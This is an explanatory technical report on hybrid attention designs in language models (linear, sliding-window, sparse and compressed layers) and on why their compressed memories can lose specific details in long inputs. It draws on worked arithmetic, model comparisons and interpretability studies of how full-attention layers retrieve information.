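# Hybrid attention, long-context retrieval and safety evaluations of long inputs

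## What is hybrid attention, and why do developers use it?

Hybrid attention is a language model design that uses fewer computing resources to process very long inputs. Most layers keep only a shortened record of the text so far, and usually a few layers keep all of it. The shortened records may lose details that matter. For example, a reviewer might load a 500-page contract file into a model and ask whether any clause lets the supplier end the agreement without notice. The model might answer that there is none, even though a one-sentence clause on page 312 allows it.

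One wrong answer of this kind proves little about the design, because models that keep everything make the same mistake. The reviewer would want to know whether hybrid models make it more often, as would anyone who relies on a model to check long transcripts for harmful actions, since a missed sentence may be the only evidence of harm.

### How attention works

A language model cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. The context window is the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once. Assuming 500 tokens a page, the contract file comes to 250,000 tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, describes models with a one-million-token window, so the file would fill a quarter of it.

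The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and attention is the step in a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token the layer computes a query, a key and a value, all of them vectors again. The query represents what the token needs from the text before it. The layer compares that query with the keys of the earlier tokens, and where query and key match well, it brings across the earlier token's value. For token *i* the arithmetic is:

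$$w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}, \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} w_{ij}\, v_j$$

Here *d* is the length of the query and key vectors, *w* is the weight that token *i* gives to token *j*, and *o* is the output. The softmax step takes exponentials and divides them by their sum, which makes the weights add up to 1.

This example uses invented numbers and treats "supplier may terminate" as three tokens, with *d* = 4. The query of "terminate" is (2, 0, 2, 0). The keys are (1, 0, 1, 0) for "supplier", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "may" and (1, 0, 0, 0) for "terminate". The dot products are 4, 0 and 2, and dividing by √4 gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1.00 and 2.72, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245. If the values are the single numbers 10, 0 and 4, the output is 7.63, and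 most of it comes from "supplier".

The attention formula does not depend on the distance between tokens, apart from any signal the model adds to mark positions. If "supplier" appeared 200,000 tokens earlier, its key and value would still be available for a match, separate from those of other tokens. This is full attention, in which each token can attend directly to every earlier token.

(Some recent models add a small twist, the attention sink: one extra learned term in the denominator. With a sink score of 2 in the example above, the three weights would sum to only 0.60, so a token can in effect take little from anywhere. Xiaomi, in its *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), found that layers with a very short memory worked noticeably worse without it.)

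### What long inputs cost

The computation and memory that full attention needs grow at different rates as the input gets longer. The computation comes from comparing every token with every token before it. For the 250,000 tokens of the contract file, that makes about 31 billion comparisons in each of the layer's heads, which are copies of the attention calculation that run in parallel. Doubling the file's length quadruples the number of comparisons.

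The model uses this memory when it writes its answer, one token at a time. Generating each token requires the keys and values of the whole file. Recomputing them at every step would waste a lot of computation, so the software stores them in the KV cache (for keys and values), which grows by the same amount with every token.

How large is it? Take an invented model with 32 layers, 8 key-value heads per layer, vectors of dimension 128, and 2 bytes for each number. One token then takes up

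$$2 \times 32 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 stands for one key and one value. The contract file needs about 33 GB, and an input of one million tokens needs about 131 GB. That is for a single user. Ten people with inputs of that length would fill 1.3 terabytes, before counting the model's own weights. The numbers are not exotic, either: DeepSeek takes 8 key-value heads of dimension 128, stored at the same precision, as its baseline and calls this one of the common configurations.

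If only 8 of the 32 layers keep full attention and the other 24 use a method that needs less memory, the cache falls to 32,768 bytes per token, or about 33 GB at one million tokens. The other 24 layers also need some memory, but the amount is fixed if they use linear attention (explained below). *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, codepointer's write-up of Moonshot's Kimi K3 model, describes a matrix of 128 × 128 numbers in place of a cache that grows with each token. If each of the 24 layers has 32 heads with one such matrix each, the matrices take about 25 MB in total at 2 bytes per number, regardless of input length. With full attention, the same 24 layers would take about 98 GB at one million tokens, nearly four thousand times as much. Developers use hybrid attention for this saving, but storing so much less is also a reason to worry about the design.

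AI agents, models that work through long tasks by calling tools, have increased the need to save memory and computation. Hugging Face's developer post *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) explains that every search result or program output goes into the context, and every later token has to attend to all of it. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's report on a later model, gives the same motive and adds that large caches also strain disks and the links between machines, because operators save them for reuse when a conversation resumes. IBM promotes its Granite 4.0 hybrids to business customers as a way to use less hardware. By the company's own figure, given by a product director, they cut memory use by up to 70%, enough for some workloads to run on one high-end chip instead of several.

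### What the cheaper layers keep

A linear-attention layer keeps no list of earlier tokens at all. It folds each token into a matrix of fixed size, the state, and answers later queries from that matrix. In the simplest version the layer adds the product of the new value and the new key to the state, and multiplies the state by a query to get an output:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\, q_t$$

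Each token takes the same amount of work however long the input is, so the total work grows in proportion to the input's length, not its square. Current versions add learned controls. Gated DeltaNet, used in Alibaba's Qwen models, has one gate for how fast old content fades and another for how strongly a new token changes the state, according to Raschka, who writes comparisons of model architectures. Kimi Delta Attention, used in Moonshot's models, learns a separate fading rate for each channel of the state. State-space layers such as Mamba-2 come from a different line of research but also carry a fixed-size state forward. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026) counts them as linear attention for that reason, and this report uses the term in the same broad sense.

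Sliding-window attention uses the ordinary softmax formula, but only over a fixed number of recent tokens. In Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, the window is 128 tokens, roughly a quarter of a page. The layer keeps those tokens intact and drops everything older. Older information can still reach the current token through successive layers, because the representation of a token 100 places back already contains information from 100 places before that. Each extra layer can in principle extend the reach by one window, but the actual reach is much shorter, according to earlier work that DeepSeek cites. DeepSeek relies on this shorter reach when it rebuilds the window caches of V4.1-Flash from only the last window of tokens, with a loss it describes as negligible.

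Sparse attention keeps the entries for all earlier tokens in the cache, but each query reads only a few of them. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates every earlier entry against the current query, and the layer then runs ordinary attention over the highest-rated ones. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November 2026, limits each query to 2,048 token positions. For the contract file, that is less than 1% of the tokens. A token that is not selected at one step can still be selected at the next, because the layer deletes nothing. Sparse attention therefore reduces computation but does not shrink the cache, and the indexer needs some extra storage of its own.

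Compressed attention shortens the list itself. The layer merges the keys and values of a block of neighbouring tokens into one entry, a weighted average whose weights the model computes from the tokens. Later queries attend to that entry instead of the individual tokens. DeepSeek-V4 uses two strengths of compression. The stronger form turns every 128 tokens into one entry and lets each query attend to all the entries. The contract file shrinks to about 1,950 entries, around four per page, and the termination clause shares an entry with neighbouring text. The milder form turns every 4 tokens into one entry, which leaves 62,500 for the file, and then applies sparse selection. Each query attends to the 512 highest-scoring entries in V4-Flash, the smaller model of the series, and the top 1,024 in V4-Pro, the larger. Both forms also include an uncompressed sliding window over the last 128 tokens,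 because a query cannot attend to a compressed entry for its own unfinished block.

Multi-head latent attention (MLA) also compresses the cache, but it does so by shrinking each token's keys and values into a smaller vector. It still keeps one entry per token rather than merging neighbouring tokens. This report therefore counts a layer with MLA and no sparse selection as full attention, although its cache is smaller than the formula above gives.

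### Which models use it

Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, a newsletter piece on open models, describes hybrid attention as a research trend that seemed to reach everyone at once, with Qwen, Kimi, Nvidia and IBM among the adopters. The table below includes their models and some newer ones. The layer counts for DeepSeek and MiMo come from the developers' own reports, except for the split between V4-Flash's two kinds of compressed layer. That split comes from *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), which uses the model as a test case. Most of the other counts are second-hand. IBM, for instance, gives no exact ratio for Granite in its own article and says only that its hybrids used the more efficient layers for more than two-thirds of the stack. The last row is based on Raschka's catalogue entry in *LLM Architecture Gallery*.

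| Model | Cheaper layers | Full-attention layers | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 48 linear (Gated DeltaNet) | 16 | 3:1 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Granite 4.0-H (1B and 7B) | 36 linear (Mamba-2) | 4 | 9:1 | Zeng and colleagues |
| Kimi Linear | 20 linear (Kimi Delta Attention) | 7 | about 3:1 | Raschka |
| Ling 2.5 | linear (Lightning Attention) | one for every 7 linear | 7:1 | Raschka |
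| Nemotron 3 Nano | 23 linear (Mamba-2) | 6 | about 4:1 | Raschka |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 40 linear (Mamba-2) | 8 | 5:1 | Raschka |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 39 sliding-window (128 tokens) | 9 | about 4:1 | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2 sliding-window, 21 compressed and sparse, 20 compressed 128:1 | none | – | *DeepSeek-V4*; *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61 compressed, with sparse selection in every other layer after the first two | none | – | *DeepSeek-V4* |
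| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 69 linear (Kimi Delta Attention) | 24 | about 3:1 | Raschka |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (September 2026) | 2 sliding-window, 38 compressed and sparse | none | – | *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (November 2026) | 69 linear, 24 sparse | none | – | Raschka |
| GLM-5.4 (November 2026) | sparse, with a 128-token window when some layers run a second time | none listed | – | Raschka |

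(Nemotron's designers count the feed-forward parts of the network as layers of their own. The table leaves those out.)

The "none" entries are exceptions to the usual account of hybrid attention, which Raschka also gives, in which most layers summarise the past while a few full-attention layers retain access to the individual tokens. That account fits Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3, but not DeepSeek-V4, where each layer has direct access only to summaries, selections from summaries, and the last 128 tokens. In November, Kimi moved partway in the same direction with K3.1 Pro, which keeps K3's 69 linear layers but replaces all 24 of its full-attention layers with sparse ones. The individual tokens remain in K3.1 Pro's cache, but whether a query reaches the right one depends on the indexer. Hybrid attention therefore includes at least two rather different designs, and a finding about whether one loses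 details may not apply to the other. MiniMax went back to full attention after releasing a hybrid model.

The developers report large savings. At one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per new token and 10% of the cache of its predecessor, DeepSeek-V3.2, which already used sparse attention. V4-Flash needs 10% of the computation and 7% of the cache. DeepSeek puts the V4 series' cache at about 2% of the size needed by the common configuration used for the invented model above. V4.1-Flash reduces the cache further. The part that grows with the input takes 890 bytes per token, compared with 131,072 for the invented model. Lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises V4.1-Flash's computation per new token by only a quarter.

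Hybrid attention accounts for only part of these savings. DeepSeek groups the possible savings by what they reduce: the size of each cache entry, the number of entries, or the number of layers that keep their own cache. These effects multiply when a model combines them, as V4.1-Flash does by storing entries at about 4 bits per number, compressing the cache along the length of the text, and letting layers share caches. A model like Qwen3.5 saves mainly in the third way, by having fewer layers with a growing cache. Speed comparisons between whole models are even harder to interpret. Ling 2.5's developers report 3.5 times the throughput of Kimi K2 at 32,000 tokens, but as Raschka points out, the two models differ in much besides attention, so the gain can't be attributed to the linear layers alone. The same caution applies to claims about quality.

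The leading closed developers generally do not publish the attention design of their flagship models, so outsiders mostly cannot fill in a row of the table for the most widely used commercial models. LLM Switchboard's *Model architectures*, a third-party catalogue, records only what developers have disclosed about proprietary models and accepts "undisclosed" as an entry, though it may have missed some disclosures. The clear exceptions are models whose weights the same companies release openly. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) counts Google's Gemma 4 and OpenAI's gpt-oss among the hybrids, and Raschka describes a mix of local and global attention in Meta's Muse Glimmer. Those releases do not show which attention design the same companies use in their paid services. If the reviewer with the contract file is using one of those services,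 she probably cannot look up whether page 312 went into a full cache or a summary.

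## Why does a compressed memory lose specific details?

If page 312 went into a summary, whether the termination clause was preserved depends on the kind of summary. Most research on lost details concerns linear attention, where the loss also follows from a short calculation.

### Interference in a fixed-size state

With the simplest update rule from the previous section, the formulas below give the state after *n* tokens, and the result of reading it with the key of token *j*, assuming every key has length 1:

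$$S_n = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i k_i^{\top}, \qquad S_n k_j = v_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i$$

The first term of the reading is the correct value. The remaining terms are interference from the other stored values, each weighted in proportion to how closely its key resembles key *j*.

In an example with invented numbers, the key (1, 0) goes with the value 10, and the key (0.6, 0.8) goes with the value 4. The state is 10 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0.6, 0.8) = (12.4, 3.2). Reading it with the first key gives 12.4 instead of 10, and reading it with the second gives 10 instead of 4.

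Keys at right angles would not interfere, because their dot product is zero. But a space of 128 dimensions has room for only 128 directions at right angles to one another, and the contract file has 250,000 tokens. How much do the keys overlap? If they point in random directions, the dot product of two of them averages zero and its square averages 1/128. (The squares of a unit vector's 128 coordinates add up to 1, and in a random direction no coordinate is larger than the others on average.) If the values are independent random vectors of length 1, they are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, so the expected squared length of the interference is

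$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|\sum_{i \neq j} (k_i \cdot k_j)\, v_i\Big\|^2 = \frac{n-1}{128}$$

The correct value has a squared length of 1, so this is also the ratio of interference to signal. The ratio is about 0.09 for 13 stored pairs, 1 for 129 and 10 for 1,281.

A model can often retrieve the right value even when interference is as strong as the signal, because it needs only enough of the vector to identify the value, and the interference is spread over 128 dimensions. With 455 stored pairs, the ratio of interference to signal is already 3.5, but along the direction of any one wrong candidate the interference has a typical size of only 0.17, against 1 for the right answer. Among tens of thousands of candidates, the largest interference is around four times the typical size, or 0.7, so the right answer usually still scores highest. With 1,281 pairs, the typical size is 0.28 and four times that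 is 1.1, so wrong answers often score higher. This is only a rough guide, because real models learn their keys and values.

Full attention instead scores each of the same keys separately and exponentiates the scores before adding anything up. Suppose the matching key scores 12, while the others, being random, mostly score within a point or two of zero. The match contributes about 163,000 to the softmax sum, and each other token contributes less than 2 on average. With 1,280 other tokens, the matching token's value gets about 99% of the weight.

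At the 250,000 tokens of the contract file, its share falls to 27%, so crowding affects full attention too. But the model can learn to produce larger queries, and a matching score of 16 brings the share back above 90%. Larger queries don't help linear attention because they amplify both the signal and the interference.

### What gates and the delta rule change

Current linear-attention layers do more than add. A decay gate shrinks the old state at every step before the layer writes the new pair:

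$$S_t = \alpha_t S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha_t \le 1$$

With a constant α of 0.99, the interference with the newest pair levels off at about 0.38 of the signal, however long the input gets. But a pair stored 1,000 tokens ago shrinks to about 0.00004 of its original size. Real gates depend on the input, so a trained model can keep α near 1 through a passage worth remembering.

The delta rule is more selective. Before writing a new pair, the layer reads what the state currently returns for the new key, and then writes only the correction:

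$$S_t = S_{t-1} + \beta_t\,(v_t - S_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^{\top} = S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top}$$

Here β sets how much of the correction the layer applies. In the two-pair example with β = 1, the state after the first pair is (10, 0). The second key would return 6 instead of 4, so the layer subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) and ends with (8.8, −1.6). The second key now returns exactly 4, and the first returns 8.8 instead of 10. This is closer than the 12.4 from plain addition, but all the remaining error is in the older pair.

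Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, list the update rules of ten architectures of this family. With the matrices transposed to match the formulas above, Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention are:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\, S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top} \quad \text{(Gated DeltaNet)}$$

$$S_t = S_{t-1}\,\mathrm{Diag}(\alpha_t)\,(I - \beta_t k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t v_t k_t^{\top} \quad \text{(Kimi Delta Attention)}$$

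They differ only in the gate, which in Gated DeltaNet is a single number per head instead of one per channel.

Changing the update rule doesn't increase the matrix's capacity. Under any rule, a 128 × 128 matrix can return arbitrary values exactly for at most 128 keys. The layer also still fades and overwrites stored information as it reads, before it has seen any later question. If the reviewer asks about termination only at the end of the file, the layer has already updated the matrix through the 188 pages that follow the clause on page 312.

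In *HLA*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured this fading in a pretrained Gated DeltaNet model. They planted a detail early in the input and found that the contribution of its 512-token chunk to the state shrank by several orders of magnitude as the model read further chunks. They also trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model, built with only Gated DeltaNet layers, on inputs of about 4,000 tokens and tested whether it could find a number planted in repetitive filler. It succeeded in 99% of cases at 4,000 tokens, 57% at 8,000, 24% at 16,000 and 11% at 32,000. Fading probably doesn't fully explain the decline, since the model wasn't trained on inputs longer than about 4,000 tokens.

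Their remedy is to keep a separate record of each completed chunk, so that each query can skip updates from irrelevant chunks. This raised the score at 32,000 tokens to 67%. But when the filler was ordinary prose, both versions found the detail in at most 3% of cases at that length. The remedy also loses part of the original saving, because the records accumulate as the input grows.

### The copying theorem

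How much can any fixed-size state hold? Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, proved a limit for a simple task: read a string of *L* tokens, then repeat it. They drew each token uniformly at random from an alphabet of *D* tokens, and counted a copy as correct only if every token was right. Their model has a finite set of possible states 𝒮 and may use any rule at all to update the state and produce output, with no limit on parameters or computing time. Its error rate must satisfy

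$$\text{error} > 1 - \frac{|\mathcal{S}|}{D^{L}}$$

The proof is a counting argument. Once the model starts to copy, its state determines its whole output, so it can produce at most |𝒮| different strings, where |𝒮| is the number of possible states. There are *D*ᴸ equally likely inputs, so a model whose state holds fewer than *L* log₂ *D* − 1 bits must fail to copy more than half of them.

For comparison, Jelassi and colleagues constructed a two-layer transformer that copies its input by lookup. It takes the last few tokens it has written, finds where the same sequence occurred in the input, and outputs the token that came next there. It can fail only if the input contains the same short sequence twice. For random strings, the width it needs grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, but its cache grows in proportion to the length.

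The theorem does not rule out exact copying of the contract file by the invented hybrid model from the previous section. DeepSeek-V4 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so each token takes about 17 bits, and the file would take 4.25 million bits even if its tokens were random. The hybrid model's 24 linear-attention layers have states of about 25 MB, or 201 million bits, so the theorem would rule out copying random strings only once they reached nearly 12 million tokens. Real text is more predictable and needs fewer bits. Jelassi and colleagues make the same point with a smaller example, and add that a model with enough memory may still not learn to use it.

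In experiments with models of about 160 million parameters, transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as the best fixed-state model to learn to copy strings of up to 300 letters. When models trained on strings of up to 50 tokens were tested on longer ones, the accuracy of the fixed-state models fell to zero almost at once, while that of the transformers declined slowly. Among pretrained models, Pythia, a transformer, was much better than similar-sized Mamba models at looking up a number in a phone book given in the input. Yet Mamba predicted ordinary text better, so its weakness at lookup had not shown up in general language scores.

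### Associative recall in ordinary text

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found that the same weakness shows up in ordinary text when a model needs associative recall, which means using a cue to retrieve what came with it before. They trained 17 models with up to 1.4 billion parameters on the same data and compared how well each predicted the next token. They singled out tokens completing a pair of words that had appeared earlier in the same input but was rare in the training data. For example, if a text has introduced "Tim Rice", the model must look back to predict "Rice" after a later "Tim".

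These recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap between full attention and the more efficient designs. At about 360 million parameters, perplexity (a measure of how uncertain the model is about the next token, where lower is better) on the recall tokens was 1.98 with full attention and 3.83 with a design called Hyena. On all other tokens, their perplexities were nearly equal, at 10.62 and 10.75. A full-attention model with 70 million parameters beat a Hyena model twenty times its size on the recall tokens.

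The work also introduced a synthetic test, multi-query associative recall, in which the model reads many random key-value pairs and then must return the values for several of the keys. The theory showed that these designs need a width that grows with the input length to solve the test, whereas full attention can solve it with a fixed width.

Both the measurements and the theory concern gated convolutions, 2023 designs that mix tokens with filters fixed in training. The delta-rule layers of Qwen and Kimi adjust their updates to the input, a property that Arora and colleagues found gated convolutions lack. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how large the gap is in current hybrids. The recall tokens are also a rough proxy, since the method counts only exact repetitions and misses a clause that the question paraphrases.

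### How much of the gap comes from training

Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the measurement with newer layers. They trained models with about 340 million parameters on 15 billion tokens of web text, using inputs of 4,096 tokens. The models differed only in their attention layers, which used either full attention or one of four kinds of linear attention, including Gated DeltaNet and Kimi Delta Attention. None was a hybrid, so the linear-attention models had no full-attention layers to retrieve information their state had lost.

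On most tokens, the linear models were about as good as full attention. The gap was largest when a rare word reappeared at least 512 tokens after its first use, with the same token before it both times. In those cases, the linear models assigned the right word roughly half the probability that full attention did. When a different token came before the word, the gap was small. The linear models were therefore mainly weak at exact lookup over a distance, which the reviewer needs if her question repeats the clause's wording.

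To test whether the cause is a lack of capacity, Lindqvist and Orvieto trained small single-layer models directly on multi-query associative recall. The number of pairs the models could recall grew in proportion to the size of the state, at about one pair for every 32 to 36 numbers in it, depending on the vocabulary. Parameter count mattered much less. At one pair per 36 numbers, a 128 × 128 matrix can hold 455 pairs, the count at which the right answer still came out ahead in the interference estimate above. One layer of their language models has eight such matrices, so they predicted a layer would recall about 3,600 pairs. When they tested layers of that size on 4,096 pairs in a 16,000-token input, DeltaNet, which uses the delta rule without a gate, recalled 3,442, and plain linear attention recalled 3,018.

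So a single layer can store thousands of associations. The language models hardly used that room. In the next test, the input was a passage of ordinary text followed by the same passage again, and the score was the share of tokens in the second copy that the model predicted correctly. With a 2,048-token passage, the full-attention model reached 95.4% and the DeltaNet model 56%. At 4,096 tokens DeltaNet fell to about 50%, roughly what it scored with no first copy to look back at. (Full attention fell to 33% at that length, but only because passage and copy together were twice as long as anything it had seen in training.)

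The researchers then fine-tuned both models on copying. DeltaNet's score rose to 99.8% at 4,096 tokens with its state size unchanged. At 16,384 tokens it scored 62%, and further training on longer passages raised that to 98%. The fine-tuned full-attention model copied perfectly up to 4,096 tokens but dropped to 3% at 8,192.

The test is easier than real copying because the model gets the correct previous tokens at each step, so one mistake does not carry over to the rest. The fine-tuning also seriously damaged DeltaNet, whose accuracy on ordinary text without an earlier copy fell from 49.4% to 22.4%. Even so, the result shows that the state was large enough, which rules out the simplest explanation of the gap. Ordinary training had not taught the model to use that capacity.

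Training did little to reward this kind of recall, because only 1.7% of tokens in the web text used here required it. The design of the gate also matters. When Lindqvist and Orvieto trained single layers to copy 4,096 random tokens, DeltaNet got 90.4% right and Gated DeltaNet 88.0%, but Kimi Delta Attention got only 48.5%. In 43.7% of Kimi Delta Attention's channels, stored content lost half its strength in less than one token, while Gated DeltaNet had learned to let it fade very little. Each figure comes from a single training run. Among the full language models, Kimi Delta Attention was the best of the four linear designs overall, so its poor copying is a failure to learn in one setting and not a fixed property of the layer.

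A milder treatment kept most of the general ability. For the last fifth of training, the researchers repeated some sentences within each input and gave more weight to tokens that depend on distant text. This raised the linear models' accuracy by an average of 18.5 percentage points on two benchmarks that test retrieval of facts from a document, but made general language modelling slightly worse. With the same treatment throughout training, Kimi Delta Attention reached 48.9%, close to the 52.1% of full attention with ordinary training. However, full attention also improved with the treatment, to about 65% after only the last fifth of training. Training explains a good part of the gap at this scale, but a sizeable difference remained when both designs received the treatment.

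### Windows, selections and blurred blocks

The other efficient layers lose details for reasons other than interference. A sliding window is the simplest case. Even in theory, the 43 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash could relay information only about 5,500 tokens through their windows, or 11 pages of the contract file, so the windows alone can't carry a clause from 188 pages back.

DeepSeek-V4 provides two, and they fail differently. In the layers with heavy compression, the entry for a 128-token block *B* is

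$$c_B = \sum_{j \in B} s_j \odot c_j$$

where *c* with index *j* is the original entry of token *j* and *s* is its weight. The symbol ⊙ means that each of the entry's 512 channels has its own weight, and in each channel the weights over the block add up to 1. As *DeepSeek-V4* sets out, the weights also depend on each token's position in the block, but not on the query, so the model has to settle what matters in a block before it knows the question.

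If all 128 tokens had equal weight, "terminate" would make up less than 1% of its entry. Training can increase that share by giving unusual words more weight in some channels. But each entry still replaces 65,536 numbers with 512, so an exact figure or a single "not" can easily become hard to distinguish from the surrounding text. At one million tokens, these layers have about 7,800 entries, and every query can attend to all of them, but text older than the 128-token window is available only in this less detailed form.

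The layers with mild compression blur much less. Each entry stands for 4 tokens and also draws on the 4 before them, so every token contributes to two entries. The risk here is selection. At one million tokens there are 250,000 entries, and the 1,024 that each query reads in V4-Pro are only 0.4% of them. In V4-Flash the share is 0.2%. The indexer chooses them by giving each entry *s* a score for the current token *t*:

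$$I_{t,s} = \sum_{h=1}^{64} w_{t,h}\, \mathrm{ReLU}\big(q_{t,h} \cdot K_s\big)$$

The sum runs over 64 small heads. Each head compares its own query with a compressed key for the entry, and ReLU sets negative scores to zero. The weights *w* depend on the current token. If the entry with the termination clause ranks 1,025th, the layer does not read it, even if it would have been useful.

V4-Pro can recover from such a miss because it makes a fresh selection in each of about 30 layers, and again for every token it generates. These selections are not independent, however, so if the question shares few cues with the clause, the indexers may well miss it every time. The layers with heavy compression can help because they always include the clause's block in some form, and a faint trace of the clause could lead later layers to the right entry. DeepSeek reports strong results at one million tokens,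 but an overall score does not measure how often the model recovers a missed clause this way.

The newer V4.1-Flash relies more heavily on selection. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*, it drops the layers that read every heavily compressed block, so each layer reads at most 512 selected entries beyond its window. To save more computation, some layers reuse an earlier layer's selection. In the second half of the network, one layer searches the whole input and builds a pool of candidates, for instance 2,048 blocks of 8 positions, and later layers search only that pool. Each block is scored by its best position, so a single strong match is enough to include it. But if the block with the clause does not make the pool, no later layer can select it until the search runs again for the next token.

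## How do the remaining full-attention layers find a detail?

In a hybrid like Qwen3.5, every fourth layer still uses full attention. These layers keep a cache entry for every token of the termination clause on page 312, even if the linear-attention layers lose it. But the cache helps only if the model attends to the right tokens. When the model starts its answer, each full-attention head matches a single query against 250,000 keys, and most of the layers that shape that query use linear attention.

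### One lookup, step by step

Zeng and colleagues traced such a lookup in Qwen3.5 and Granite 4.0. Their prompts contain a dictionary of eight pairs (cherry=steel, mango=wood and so on), followed by a question such as "What is the value of mango?" The prompt supplies the start of the answer, so the next token should be "wood". The four models they studied most closely got at least 99% of these questions right.

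To see where the answer appears, the researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after a chosen layer and sent the result straight to the output. The model has 32 layers, numbered from 0. When they cut it anywhere before layer 19, it did no better than guessing among the eight values. Once they included layer 19, which has full attention, accuracy rose two-thirds of the way from guessing to the full model's level. Scores on general-knowledge benchmarks instead rose gradually with depth. Zeng and colleagues call layer 19 the reader.

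The linear-attention layers come in blocks of three, with a full-attention layer after each block. The first block preserves the identity of each token, so that later layers can tell "mango" from "cherry". Setting the output of its linear attention to zero cut retrieval accuracy to 0.01. That number overstates the block's role in retrieval, because the change damaged the model generally, raising perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to over 1,000. A much simpler substitute, one fixed linear map applied to each token separately, restored retrieval accuracy to 1.00.

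The block just before the reader, layers 16 to 18, has the more specific role of directing layer 19's attention to the right entry. When the researchers removed this block, layer 19's attention on that entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, less than an even split over the eight entries would give. The model still answered every question correctly because later full-attention layers compensated, but its preference for the right value over a wrong one fell by about half.

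Removing a block can show that a model needs it, but not what it contributes. To test the block's contribution, Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, one about "banana" and one about "ginger". They copied the block's output at the last token from the banana run into the ginger run and left the rest of the ginger prompt unchanged. The model then gave banana's value in 99% of pairs, and in 97% and 98% with two other prompt formats. Layer 19's attention also moved to banana's entry. Copying any other block's output changed nothing.

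The transplanted output could work through the reader's query or the keys of the dictionary entries. To separate these, the researchers recomputed layer 19's attention with parts from different runs. The right entry got the most attention in only about half of the prompts when the query was computed without the block, but in all of them when only the keys were. So the block mainly builds the query. It keeps the target of the search in its state. Copying only the three layers' states from one run to the other, just before the last token, redirected 99% of answers.

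This is a much easier task for a fixed-size state than the one in the previous section. The state only has to hold what the question is about, not the contract file. The model read the question a few tokens earlier, so interference from hundreds of pages probably matters little. The full-attention layer then retrieves the detail from the file.

The mechanism does not seem specific to one model family. Zeng and colleagues took the query-building block from Qwen3.5-0.8B and put it into Granite 4.0 1B, which uses a different kind of linear attention. They changed neither model's weights and added only linear maps to translate between the two models' internal representations. Granite answered 92% of the questions correctly, compared with 1% when its own block was removed and not replaced.

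All of this comes from experiments on dictionaries with eight entries, where the question repeats the key word for word. The contract file has 250,000 tokens, and the reviewer's question may share almost no words with the clause. The experiments show how a lookup works when it succeeds, but not how often it succeeds in a long document. The question also always comes last in these experiments. If the reviewer gives her instruction first and pastes the 500 pages after it, the model has to keep track of what to look for across the whole file or look the instruction up again.

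### Retrieval heads

Even within a reader layer, most heads contribute little to the lookup. Wu and colleagues, in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2025), gave the name retrieval heads to the small set of attention heads that locate a detail in the input and copy it forward. Researchers usually find them with a needle test, which hides a known detail in long filler text and asks the model for it. Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures*, score each head *h* by how much attention it pays to the hidden detail:

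$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} \; \sum_{j \in N(x)} w^{(h)}_{qj}(x)$$

Here 𝒳 is the set of test prompts, *N*(*x*) is the set of positions of the needle's tokens in prompt *x*, and *w* is the attention weight from the last input token *q* to token *j*. A head with a score of 0.8 puts, on average, 80% of its attention on the needle's tokens, which are a handful out of thousands.

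Bick, Xing and Gu describe a gather-and-aggregate division of labour between such heads in *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025). Some heads gather a piece of local information, such as the pair "mango=wood", into a single token's representation. Other heads aggregate the relevant pieces by bringing them to the position where the model is writing its answer. In hybrids, the attention layers do the aggregating. Zeng and colleagues point out that their own first block resembles the gathering step and their reader does the aggregating, but that the gather-and-aggregate account has no counterpart to their block that builds the query.

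*Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (2026) describes a hybrid that keeps only 20 of the 512 attention heads in Llama-3.2-1B, a full-attention model. Its developers ranked the heads by how much accuracy on a key-value lookup dropped without them, kept the top 20, and converted the other 492 into state-space heads. When they then disabled the hybrid's heads one at a time, they found that only 5 of the 492 converted heads mattered about as much for retrieval as the attention heads did.

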